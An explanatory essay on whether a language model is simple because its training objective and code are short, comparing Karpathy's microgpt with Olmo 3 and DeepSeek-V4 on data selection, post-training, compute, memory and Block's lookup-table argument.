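# Is a language model simple because its training objective is simple? Code size against data, weights, memory and compute

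## The short objective, the large model, and the inference between them

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are the units that the model reads and predicts. Depending on the model, a token is a word, part of a word or a single character, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them.

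A neural network turns the text into probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called weights, or parameters. They start random, and training changes them a little at a time to improve the probabilities.

"Better" needs a measure, and the measure is the training objective: the quantity that training lowers. In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, the objective is

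L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, x_t is the token at position t, and p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities and flips the sign. The result is usually called cross-entropy loss. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

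One prediction is enough to see it work. The opening "The capital of Denmark is" comes from Jason Wei's *Some intuitions about large language models*, a blog post from his time as a researcher at OpenAI. Suppose that a model spreads its probability over only three candidates, with these made-up figures:

| Candidate token | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 0.5 | 1.00 bit |
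| located | 0.3 | 1.74 bits |
| London | 0.2 | 2.32 bits |

If the text continues with "Copenhagen", the loss at this position is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. Training then adjusts the weights to give "Copenhagen" a higher probability. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be 0.15 bits, and at 1 it would be zero. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that follows, so training on a text that wrongly named London would raise the probability of "London" by the same rule.

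The formula contains nothing about Denmark, grammar or arithmetic. It is the same for every text and every size of network, and Wei calls next-word prediction "an extremely simple task". Whether the trained model is also simple is a separate question, though it is easy to infer the model's simplicity from the objective's.

### A complete training program in 200 lines

The code can be nearly as short as the formula suggests. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, the result of about a decade of on-and-off work cutting language models down to their essentials. It is a single file of about 200 lines of Python that trains a small GPT (the type of network behind ChatGPT) and generates text with it, using only Python's standard library. The file is about 9 kilobytes by a rough character count, including comments.

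The file does everything in order. It loads the data, 32,033 first names, downloading them if they are not already there. A tokenizer gives each of the 26 letters a number and adds one marker for the start and end of a name, which makes a vocabulary of 27. Then comes the network, with 4,192 weights. The matrix sizes in Karpathy's code show where they sit:

- 864 in two tables, one that turns each token into a list of 16 numbers and one that turns such a list back into a score for each token
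- 256 in a table that marks each letter's position in the name
- 1,024 in the attention block, the only place where the calculation for one letter can draw on earlier letters
- 2,048 in a block that processes each position on its own.

A training step takes one name, runs it through the network letter by letter and computes the loss in two lines of arithmetic. The automatic differentiation engine, a separate piece of code, then works backwards through every operation to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss. An optimiser called Adam adjusts all 4,192 weights to lower it. After 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on Karpathy's laptop, the loss has fallen from about 3.3 nats (4.75 bits) to about 2.37 nats (3.42 bits). The starting loss is log 27, the loss from an even guess among all 27 tokens, and the final loss corresponds to an even guess among roughly 11. The run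 uses only about 3% of the names in the file, but the model still produces new ones such as "kamon" and "vialan", along with real ones such as "anna".

In the comment at the top of the script, Karpathy calls the file the complete algorithm and adds, "Everything else is just efficiency." He lists what separates the script from a commercial model: trillions of tokens of text, hundreds of billions of weights, thousands of processors running for months, and later training stages that turn a text-completer into a chatbot. He holds that none of this alters the core algorithm. The claim is fair as a statement about the algorithm. For instance, his differentiation engine gives the same gradients on a worked example as PyTorch, the standard professional library.

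The figure of "200 lines" depends on who writes the code and what they include. *The Illustrated MicroGPT* quotes Karpathy on cutting an earlier version from 243 lines to 200, and *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) traces how he did it. At first, every operation had its own small function for working backwards. In the final version, each operation stores its derivatives as plain numbers, and one loop does the rest. This removed 18% of the lines without changing the mathematics. A fuller system takes more code. Willison (2025) puts nanochat, Karpathy's package for training a small chatbot and talking to it in a browser, at around 8,000 lines, though even that is short compared with the models in question.

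The length of the script is also almost unrelated to the size of the network it defines. In microgpt the number of weights is 12 × layers × width² + 70 × width, where width is the length of the lists of numbers that pass through the network. One layer and a width of 16 give 4,192 weights. Karpathy describes the largest models as having widths above 10,000 and more than 100 layers. Changing the width from 16 to 10000 and the number of layers from 1 to 100 adds five characters to the script, which then defines a network of about 120 billion weights. The definition is complete, though plain Python on a laptop could never train the network.

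### What "the model" can refer to

Someone who calls a language model simple could be talking about the specification, the weights or the learned function.

The specification is everything people write down to define a training run: the objective, the architecture, the optimiser and the settings. It doesn't include the data or the resulting weights. For microgpt, it is the 200-line script without the file of names.

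The weights are the numbers that training produces, and microgpt has 4,192 of them. The learned function is the mapping those weights define from any context to a probability for each possible next token. In microgpt, it covers every string of up to 15 letters, whether or not the string is a name.

Even in a program as small as microgpt, the learned function can change while the specification stays the same. At the first training step microgpt's loss is 3.37 nats, slightly worse than chance, and by the end it is around 2.37. The specification and the number of weights have not changed, but the model has gone from producing noise to producing strings that look like names. The learned function also depends on the data. Karpathy points out that a user can replace the names with city names, English words or short poems, and the model will learn to generate those without any other change to the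 code.

Karpathy had made much the same distinction in an earlier essay, *Software 2.0*. In ordinary programming, people write source code and a compiler turns it into a file that the machine runs. He argued that with neural networks, the source code is the dataset and the architecture, and training does the compiling. If the analogy holds, microgpt's source includes its dataset of names as well as its 200 lines of code. For a large model, the dataset is trillions of tokens long.

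### From short code to a simple model

Programmers who write very small versions of these systems often conclude that the systems are simple. Carlini (2023), in *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2*, fitted all the code needed to run GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, into a program shorter than many emails, and called it a demonstration of "how simple neural networks actually are". *GPT-2 in One Function* opens by stating that GPT-2 "is not a complicated model" and supports this with 70 lines of Python.

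Spelled out, the inference goes like this:

1. The training objective is short. It fits in one formula.
2. The code that applies the objective is short. It fits in a few hundred lines.
3. What a short specification produces is simple.
4. So the trained model is simple.

The first two premises are true, or close enough, for microgpt. Whether the argument works depends on the third premise and on what "model" refers to in the conclusion. If it refers to the specification, the conclusion only repeats the premises. The remarks about Carlini's program and the 70-line function are most plausible on that reading, because both programs take the weights as an input. Carlini says that nothing is missing "except for the actual model weights". The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.6 billion weights by Karpathy's figure. At the four bytes each that Carlini's program reads, they fill 6.4 gigabytes, about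 two million times the length of the program.

If the conclusion is about the weights or the learned function, it is a substantive claim and needs premise 3. That premise is somewhat plausible because it matches experience with ordinary software, where people specify the behaviour in code and a 200-line program usually does only a few things. In microgpt, the model learns its behaviour from data during training. Wei draws nearly the opposite conclusion from premise 3, arguing that a simple objective combined with complex data can lead to highly intelligent behaviour. His examples include predicting next words that require translation, geography or a sum such as 3 + 8 + 4. If he is right, premise 3 is false for large models, at least if "simple" describes what the model can do. A related dispute, over whether a language model "just predicts the next word", concerns what happens inside the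 network. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls the emphasis on prediction "a confusion of levels".

### From billions of weights to a complex model

There is an equally natural inference in the other direction, and it starts from size. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy*, another tutorial in miniature, says that what makes large language models special is that they are very big and that their training used a lot of data. *Intro to Large Language Models* (2024), a summary of a talk by Karpathy, gives a concrete case. Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, amounts to two files: about 500 lines of C code to run it, and a list of 70 billion weights that takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. From there:

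1. The trained model contains billions of weights.
2. Training set those weights, and the output depends on them.
3. Anything that depends on billions of separately adjusted numbers is complex.
4. So the trained model is complex.

Again the first premise is true, and the argument depends on the third, which is false as a general rule. A change to microgpt shows why. Setting the 432 weights in its last table, which turns lists of numbers into scores, to zero makes every score zero. The model then gives each of the 27 tokens a probability of 1/27, whatever the text and whatever the values of the other 3,760 weights. The same edit to the 120-billion-weight version gives the same function, so an enormous file can hold a function that is about as simple as a function can be.

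A defender of the inference can fairly reply that nobody trains a network to do that, and that premise 2 rules it out because the output no longer depends on most of the weights. But the argument then depends on how much the weights affect the output and whether many of them do the same job, which counting them cannot settle. The count does give an upper limit. The weights of Llama 2 70B take up 140 gigabytes, which hold at most about 1.1 trillion bits, so writing down its learned function takes no more than that plus the short program that runs it, though it may need far fewer bits.

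### What would count as evidence

Either inference can be useful without being a proof. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis, and should increase our belief in it, if the observation is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Smoke is evidence of fire in this sense, even though smoke machines also produce it.

The same formula for L produced both the names model and a pretrained model with hundreds of billions of weights. Since simple and complex models pretrained in this way share that formula, its shortness is no evidence of which kind a given model is. It could still be evidence in a wider comparison, say between neural networks and systems whose makers wrote thousands of rules by hand, if short specifications do tend to go with simple results across that wider group.

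Whether a language model is simple depends on what "simple" means. It can refer to the length of the model's specification, the resources needed to run it, the number of bits in its full description, the amount of computation used to produce it, how much structure it has learned, or how far a person can follow its mechanism. These measures can give different answers. The specifications of microgpt and its 120-billion-weight variant differ by only five characters, but the variant needs tens of millions of times as much arithmetic to predict one token.

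## How much of the specification is short

The argument that a language model is simple because its code is short starts from two premises, that the objective fits in one formula and that the code that applies it fits in a few hundred lines. Both are true of microgpt. To make a modern chatbot, people also have to choose the training text, settle many details that microgpt handles crudely or skips, and train the model further on other objectives.

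### The formula leaves the text open

The loss L depends on the weights and on the text x_1 … x_T. Training changes the weights but not the text, so the formula doesn't define a task until someone supplies the text.

Suppose that an answer directly follows a question 90% of the time in a collection of quiz pages and 10% of the time in a collection of essays. A model that only has to predict whether an answer or more prose comes next gets its lowest loss on the quiz pages by giving an answer a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is then 0.47 bits per question. On the essays, the same probabilities give an average loss of 3.0 bits per question, three times that of an even guess. A model trained on the essays would learn the opposite probabilities by minimising the same formula.

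The instruction "predict the next token" is therefore incomplete without the rules for choosing the text. People write those rules down, so they are part of the specification, even though the text itself isn't.

### Choosing 5.9 trillion tokens

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes such rules in detail. Olmo 3 is a family of language models with 7 billion or 32 billion weights. Its makers, led by the Allen Institute for AI, released the finished models, the intermediate weights, the training data and the code.

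Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team began with 252.6 billion documents and cut them down in stages:

1. Filters removed pages on a blocklist of addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. This left 38.8 billion.
2. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion.
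3. A third pass cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from inside documents, which left 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the original number.
4. One classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics and another scored their quality. Splitting each topic into 20 quality tiers gave 480 groups.

The team trained the quality classifier on examples of good and bad text. The good examples were mostly instructions with responses, plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum, and conversations with chatbots, and the bad examples were a sample of web pages. A high score therefore meant that a page resembled an explanation or a helpful answer.

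The team then had to decide how much of each kind of text to use. They trained many small models of 30 million weights on different mixtures, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to a set of test questions. From these results they estimated which mixture would do best on average. They also allowed the best web pages to appear up to seven times. The final mixture looked quite different from the cleaned pool:

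| Source | Share of the cleaned pool | Share of the training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

This procedure adds an objective that the loss formula doesn't contain. The large model learns to predict text that the team picked to improve scores on particular tests. When they gave more weight to tests of question answering, mathematics or coding, the same procedure produced different mixtures.

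The choice of text can matter a great deal even when the formula stays fixed. After pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens, the 7-billion-weight model had a "midtraining" stage on another 100 billion, with more mathematics, code, questions and worked reasoning. Its average score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on the mathematics tests and from 19.8 to 31.9 on coding, though the new text was less than 2% of the total.

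Some of that gain may have come from shrinking the weight adjustments during midtraining, which can raise scores by itself. A smaller experiment controlled for this. The team continued training one model on 10 billion tokens of web pages, and another on a mixture in which half the tokens were multiple-choice questions rewritten from Reddit threads. The second scored 3 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

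The written recipe also depends on trained models, whose weights nobody wrote by hand. The quality filter is one. By the team's labels, about 57.5 billion of the 100 billion midtraining tokens are synthetic, and much of that text came from other language models. A model's name takes up only a few characters in the recipe, but regenerating the data would require all of the model's weights.

### What changes speed and what changes the result

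Karpathy describes everything beyond his 200 lines as efficiency. Whether he's right depends on how strictly one reads the word. On a strict reading, a feature affects only speed if a run without it would end with the same weights, given exact arithmetic and unlimited time. Most of the differences between microgpt and Olmo 3 fail that test:

| Part of training | microgpt | Olmo 3 | Would it change the weights? |
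|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One number at a time in Python | Large arrays on up to 1,024 GPUs | Only through rounding |
| Precision | Python's standard 64-bit numbers | 16-bit numbers | Only through rounding |
| Tokenizer | 26 letters and a marker | Adapted from an OpenAI tokenizer | Yes |
| Attention | All earlier letters | Only the latest 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers | Yes |
| Text per step | One name | 4 or 8 million tokens | Yes |
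| Learning rate | Straight-line fall to zero | 2,000-step rise, then a curved fall | Yes |
| Data order | One random shuffle | Successive stages with different mixtures | Yes |
| Final weights | Those from the last step | An average of three late versions, for the 32-billion-weight base model | Yes |

Even the meaning of the loss depends on the tokenizer. If a token averages four bytes of text, a loss of 2 bits per token is 0.5 bits per byte. A model that reads one byte at a time and has a loss of 1 bit per token is doing worse, although its loss per token is lower. To avoid this problem, Ettinger and colleagues used bits per byte in their small-scale tests.

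Restricting attention was partly a way to save computation, but it also changed the function, since most layers could no longer draw directly on distant text. Similarly, changing the schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, leads to different weights even with the same data and number of steps.

Rounding is harder to classify, because people choose a number format for speed and memory, but the format also changes the results of some arithmetic. Olmo 3 uses a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has no number between 1 and about 1.008. Adding 0.003 to a weight of exactly 1 stored in that format leaves it unchanged.

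The random starting weights also affect the function a model learns, though for larger models the effect seems to shrink later in training. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes a 2025 experiment by Fehlauer and colleagues on models that saw the same data in the same order but started from different random weights. The models' predictions became alike early in training and then diverged, and later the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again.

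Karpathy's claim is still reasonable if "efficiency" means getting better predictions for a given amount of computing. Most of these choices also take only a few lines to write down. Finding good ones takes more work. For the mathematics portion of midtraining, the Olmo team considered 25 sources and ran more than 80 short training experiments before settling on five. The specification lists those five sources but omits most of the work of selecting them.

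### Counting the lines

Karpathy's projects show how the code grows as it does more. His microgpt has 200 lines. His nanoGPT, which trains medium-sized models, had about 600, according to Willison's *nanoGPT* (2023), and Willison later reported about 8,000 for the chatbot package nanochat.

These counts aren't quite comparable, because microgpt includes its own code for backpropagation. The two larger projects use the PyTorch library for that, and its code isn't counted.

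For a production system, a single line count means even less. The Olmo release lists seven code packages: two for training, three for preparing data and two for evaluation. OLMo-core, the pretraining package, also saves progress, collects measurements and converts models between file formats. Code for these tasks adds many lines without changing what the model learns. The line count also stays the same when someone edits a number in the data mixture, even though that edit can change the result.

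The second premise is therefore true of the training loop, but not of all the code a team needs to prepare the data, run a large training job and turn the result into a chatbot.

### Post-training adds other objectives

Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. Post-training turns it into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before answering, went through three stages of post-training: imitation, preference learning and reinforcement learning.

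Imitation uses the same formula as pretraining, but, as Karpathy describes it, the developer swaps the documents for conversations and keeps training. The Olmo team used about 2.25 million examples for its 32-billion-weight model. The largest group, about 753,000 mathematics examples, repeated some problems up to 16 times with different solutions. Other language models wrote most of the responses, and the team filtered them, for instance by running code against test cases. A set of 290 prompts dealt with the model's identity, and the team removed responses that attributed the model to another developer.

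Preference learning uses a different formula. Each example has a prompt, a preferred response c and a rejected response r. The Olmo team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose standard loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(β[log(p(c)/p₀(c)) − log(p(r)/p₀(r))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a whole response, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts.

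At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69 nats. If β is 0.1, and the log-probability of the preferred response rises by 5 nats while that of the rejected one falls by 5, the loss drops to 0.31. It also drops to 0.31 if the preferred response falls by 2 nats and the rejected one falls by 12. In the second case the model has become worse at predicting the preferred response, so the pretraining formula would give a higher loss on that response.

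The Olmo team also found that further imitation of responses from Qwen3 32B, a model of similar size, made their model worse. They then paired Qwen3 32B's responses with weaker ones from a much smaller Qwen model and used the pairs for preference learning. The score of their 32-billion-weight model on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 to 70.7 over the preference stage. The contrast between good and bad answers seems to have provided something useful that further imitation of the good answers did not.

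In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a scoring procedure assigns each one a reward. Training raises the average reward:

J = average of r(x, y) over responses y that the model generates for prompts x

For a mathematics problem, a program can set the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each solution's score is its reward minus this average, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the Olmo team removed such groups. Training uses no reference text to specify which token should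 come next, and two very different solutions can receive the same reward.

The Olmo team used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Where a program couldn't check a response, another language model judged it. The reward formula is short, but the procedure for computing r can include answer checkers, test programs and a second language model.

The first release of the 32-billion-weight model had 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and a later release continued to 2,300. The rewards evidently changed the model's behaviour. The extra steps raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 72.5 to 78.1, and on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1, but its score on AlpacaEval, a chat test, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

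Some companies also write long documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Each is well over 10,000 words, which at six characters a word is more than six times the size of the microgpt file. These documents are part of the specification, even though the training loop doesn't contain them. They can affect the weights only if people or models use them to write training examples or to score responses.

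### Whether a chatbot is still a next-token predictor

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper argues that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors, as chatbots are often described, because training a predictor was only the first step in making them and post-training came after it.

Her main illustration is GPT-2 without any post-training. When she asked who was president in 1880, it continued her words as if they came from a history book and made up the details. When she asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, it again just continued the text, whereas a post-trained model attempted the poem.

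In the comments, a reader replied that "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors". On this view, post-training shifts the predictions, but the pretrained model already contains almost all of the information. Astral Codex Ten reports the same objection from other commenters, who described the later stages as layers added to a system that still works by prediction.

Part of the disagreement is about what "predictor" means. The reply is right that the network takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next token, both before and after post-training. But Piper is right about the objective. After preference learning and reinforcement learning, those probabilities also reflect which responses earned a higher score, so they are no longer just estimates of how often a token would follow in some collection of text.

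One of her supporting arguments is weaker. She asks how a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request if it only produces likely tokens. But surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for it, so a good enough predictor could write it too.

She also claims that almost all of the intelligent behaviour we see in AI systems comes from the work done after pretraining. That is hard to accept as a general claim, because the 32-billion-weight Olmo model already scored 80.6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, before post-training. GPT-2 is much smaller and older, so we can't infer from its failures what a recent pretrained model lacks.

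The Olmo result only partly supports the reply, though. Midtraining had included instructions, worked reasoning and synthetic problems, some of it designed to raise that score. The model learned from this material with the ordinary next-token loss, but people had selected and generated it to teach the model to solve problems. Pretraining used over 90% of the compute, but that share doesn't measure how much of the final behaviour came from pretraining.

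Only the core of the specification is short. It consists of a next-token loss, a network definition and a loop that adjusts the weights. The full specification also includes the rules for selecting text, the settings, two further objectives, the reward procedures and sometimes a long document about behaviour. Even so, it is probably much smaller than the weights. The code of nanochat takes up about 330 kilobytes. If everything written for Olmo 3 came to 30 times that, or about 10 megabytes, it would still be 6,400 times smaller than the 64 gigabytes that 32 billion weights occupy at two bytes each. Making the model would also require the trillions of tokens of text and the other trained models named in the recipe.

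## What the weights cost to make, store and run

A specification of about 10 megabytes can still require an enormous amount of computation. Training the model and then generating each token both take arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The weights take up storage, and the model needs extra memory for the text it is processing.

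### Six operations for each weight

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. Each weight w in a table connects an input number h to an output number. In the forward pass, which computes the probabilities, the computer performs 2 operations with each weight, multiplying w by h and adding the product to a running total for that output.

The backward pass finds how each weight affects the loss. It starts from g, the rate at which the loss changes with the output, and computes two products for each weight. The first, g × h, shows how the loss depends on the weight, and the computer adds it to a total for that weight. The second, g × w, shows how the loss depends on the input, and the computer passes it back to the previous layer. Each product takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes 4 operations per weight.

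For example, let w = 0.5, h = 3 and g = −2. The forward pass adds 1.5 to the output. The backward pass adds −6 to the total for the weight and −1 to the total for the input. The −6 means that raising w would lower the loss, so this token pushes w upwards.

For a model that uses N weights on each token and trains on D tokens, this gives two rules:

- training costs about 6ND FLOP
- generating a token costs about 2N FLOP, because it needs only the forward pass.

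In a University of Washington lecture, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) count the operations for one weight in the same way. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the rule for whole tables of weights. EleutherAI, a research group, credits papers from OpenAI and DeepMind with proposing the formula and checking it experimentally.

Both rules are approximate because they leave out the part of attention that compares each token with earlier ones, a step that multiplies computed numbers by each other and uses no weights. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of this omitted arithmetic to the rest, in a standard design, as the context length divided by eight times the network's width. At a width of 8,192, the omitted arithmetic equals the rest when the context reaches about 65,000 tokens, so the rules work well for short texts but not for very long ones.

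### The figures for a large model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives enough detail to work through every cost. Its larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. The training cost was therefore about

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Generating a token takes about 2 × 49 billion, or 98 billion, FLOP. Training took as much arithmetic as generating 99 trillion tokens, three times the number the model was trained on. A service that generated a trillion tokens a day would use as much compute as training did in 99 days. This is why Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a set of study cards for an interview with a chip designer, writes a model's total compute as the sum of pretraining, reinforcement learning and use.

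Storage is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. V4-Pro's weights would fill 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. DeepSeek stores most of them in 4 bits each, which reduces the total to roughly 0.8 terabytes.

The extra memory is mostly the attention cache. As the model reads a token, each layer computes a "key" and a "value" for it, two lists of numbers that later tokens use to find that token and draw information from it. Keeping these lists saves the model from computing them again for every new token. In a standard design the cache takes

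2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 counts the key and the value. A "head" is one of several copies of the attention calculation that run side by side, and a common configuration keeps keys and values for 8 heads of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number. With V4-Pro's 61 layers, that configuration would need about 250 kilobytes per token, or 250 gigabytes for a million tokens.

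*DeepSeek-V4* puts the model's cache at about 2% of the size of that common configuration's, which would be around 5 gigabytes. The cache is small partly because about half the layers merge every 4 tokens into a single entry and the other half merge every 128. Each entry is also compact, holding 512 numbers in 576 bytes and serving as both key and value. For a million tokens, the layers that merge every 4 tokens need about 4.3 gigabytes and the others about 0.14. Much of the rest is an index that helps the model choose which entries to read.

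The same formulas work for microgpt:

| Resource | microgpt | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.8 × 10⁸ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Generating one token | 8,400 FLOP | 98 billion FLOP |
| Weights | 34 kilobytes at 8 bytes each | 3.2 terabytes at 2 bytes each |
| Attention cache at full context | 4 kilobytes for 16 tokens | About 5 gigabytes for a million tokens |

The training figure for microgpt assumes about seven tokens per name. Training V4-Pro took about 50 million billion times as much arithmetic as training microgpt. V4-Pro's specification is also much longer, but by a far smaller factor.

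### Total weights and active weights

V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. The block that processes each position separately has many versions, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, whereas in an ordinary, "dense" network every token passes through all the weights in each layer.

Each layer of V4-Pro has 384 of these experts. In most layers, a small learned calculation scores every expert for the current token. The six experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer combines their outputs. In the first three layers, a fixed rule picks the experts based only on which token it is. Each layer also has one additional expert that processes every token.

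Each expert contains three tables of 7,168 by 3,072 weights, about 66 million in total. With 384 experts in each of 61 layers, the experts contain 1.55 trillion weights, nearly all of the model. For each token, the model chooses six of these experts per layer, which together contain 24 billion weights across all layers. The always-active expert, the attention layers and the other shared parts bring the number of weights used for each token to 49 billion.

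The next token may need different experts, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory. Memory therefore follows the total number of weights, and arithmetic follows the active number. The difference shows up clearly when Mistral Large 4, for which Mistral (2026) gives both counts, stands beside DeepSeek's two models and the older, dense Llama 2 70B:

| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Storage at 2 bytes | FLOP per token |
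|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.2 terabytes | 98 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 2.1 terabytes | 104 billion |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 0.57 terabytes | 26 billion |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 0.14 terabytes | 140 billion |

V4-Pro has about 23 times as many weights as Llama 2 70B but needs 30% less arithmetic per token. Number of weights and arithmetic per token therefore rank the two models in opposite orders, so anyone who infers a model's complexity from its size has to decide which measure to use.

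Neither count fully predicts how fast a model runs, because chips also have to fetch data from memory. MatX, a chip company, explains that generating each token involves loading the weights and the attention cache for all the previous tokens. A server that handles many users at once can load the weights once for all of them, but it normally has to load a separate cache for each user because their texts differ. With the common configuration above, a hundred users with million-token texts would need 25 terabytes of cache, about eight times the space of V4-Pro's weights at two bytes each. With DeepSeek's design, they would need about half a terabyte.

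### Thirty billion years of Python

How long would a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP take in microgpt's style, with one number at a time in plain Python? The original script does about 1.8 × 10⁸ FLOP in about a minute, or 3 million per second. Allowing for a faster machine, suppose it managed 10 million per second:

10²⁵ ÷ 10⁷ = 10¹⁸ seconds ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰ years

That is more than twice the age of the universe. Ten thousand specialised chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would finish in about 29 days.

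The Python version would also run out of memory. Microgpt wraps every number in a Python object and keeps the result of every operation until the backward pass. At roughly 100 bytes per object, 1.6 trillion weights would take 160 terabytes. Processing a single 4,000-token stretch of text, about the length V4-Pro trained on at first, would produce about 4 × 10¹⁴ intermediate results, which would take about 40,000 terabytes.

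Karpathy described everything beyond his script as "just efficiency", which would include this gap of about 11 orders of magnitude. This is still true of the algorithm, since a slow run would produce the same weights as a fast one if the arithmetic matched.

The word "just" is harder to defend, because nobody can use or test weights that take thirty billion years to compute. Before anyone had trained large networks, people could learn very little about how they would behave from knowing that a short program defined them. To find out, they had to run the program or something close to it, and that required the efficient version.

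Scale also brings problems that extra time wouldn't solve. During V4-Pro's training, the loss sometimes jumped, and the jumps could return even after the team went back to an earlier save. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that two changes kept training stable. When the loss spiked, the team temporarily used slightly older weights to choose experts. They also capped certain intermediate values at 10. The team said they could not yet fully explain in theory why these changes worked. Both changes alter the calculation itself, and a patient programmer running an exact but slow copy of the original network might have hit the same jumps.

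### Trading memory for arithmetic

A program can often trade memory against arithmetic by either storing results or computing them again. Without the attention cache, for example, generating one token after a million-token text would mean processing the whole text again, which would take roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP instead of 10¹¹, even before counting the comparisons between tokens. Mistral's prices reflect this difference. It charges $0.70 per million tokens of new input, and $0.07 if its servers have already processed and cached that input.

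Training can use less memory in exchange for more arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a network with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 would need about 84 terabytes to store all the intermediate results that the backward pass uses for a batch of 4 million tokens. Engineers instead store some of them and recompute the rest, which produces the same weights apart from rounding.

Taken to the extreme, storage can replace the network altogether. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To reproduce its predictions for every ten-token context, someone could write a table with one row per context and a probability for each possible next token in that row. The table would have

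50,257¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷ rows

and about 5 × 10⁵¹ probabilities, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Using it would take almost no arithmetic, since the program would only find the right row and read it. The largest version of GPT-2 does the same job with 1.6 billion weights and about 3.2 billion FLOP per token. On these contexts the network and the table compute the same function, so their huge difference in size can't come from the function itself.

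Such tables grow quickly as they take more letters into account. A table that used only the previous letter would have 27 rows of 27 probabilities, or 729 numbers, far fewer than microgpt's 4,192 weights. A table that used the previous two letters would need about 19,000 numbers, and one that covered every string of up to 15 letters, as microgpt does, would need about 1.7 × 10²¹ rows.

Most ten-token sequences are gibberish, so a fairer comparison would leave them out. If every position had only 20 sensible continuations, there would be about 10¹³ ten-token contexts, and a large data centre could store a table with one short row for each. But at 100 tokens there would be about 10¹³⁰ contexts, far too many to store.

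### Block's table and Aaronson's reply

The philosopher Ned Block built an argument on a table of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. When a judge types an opening remark, a machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After each of the judge's replies, it finds a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and again prints the next line. For that hour the machine would talk as sensibly as a person.

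Block held that it would have no intelligence of its own, and that any intelligence in its answers would belong to the programmers. He was arguing against the view that behaving intelligently is enough for being intelligent. If he's right, two systems can give the same answers to everything and still differ in intelligence because they arrive at those answers differently.

Block accepted the objection that nobody could ever build the machine. He replied that his point was about the concept of intelligence, so it was enough that the machine could exist in principle.

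The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took the size of the table more seriously in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He pointed out that, for any fixed length of conversation, a table of this kind proves that there is a program that would pass the test. Anyone who says that no computer could ever pass must therefore mean that every such program would be too big or too slow, which is a claim about resources.

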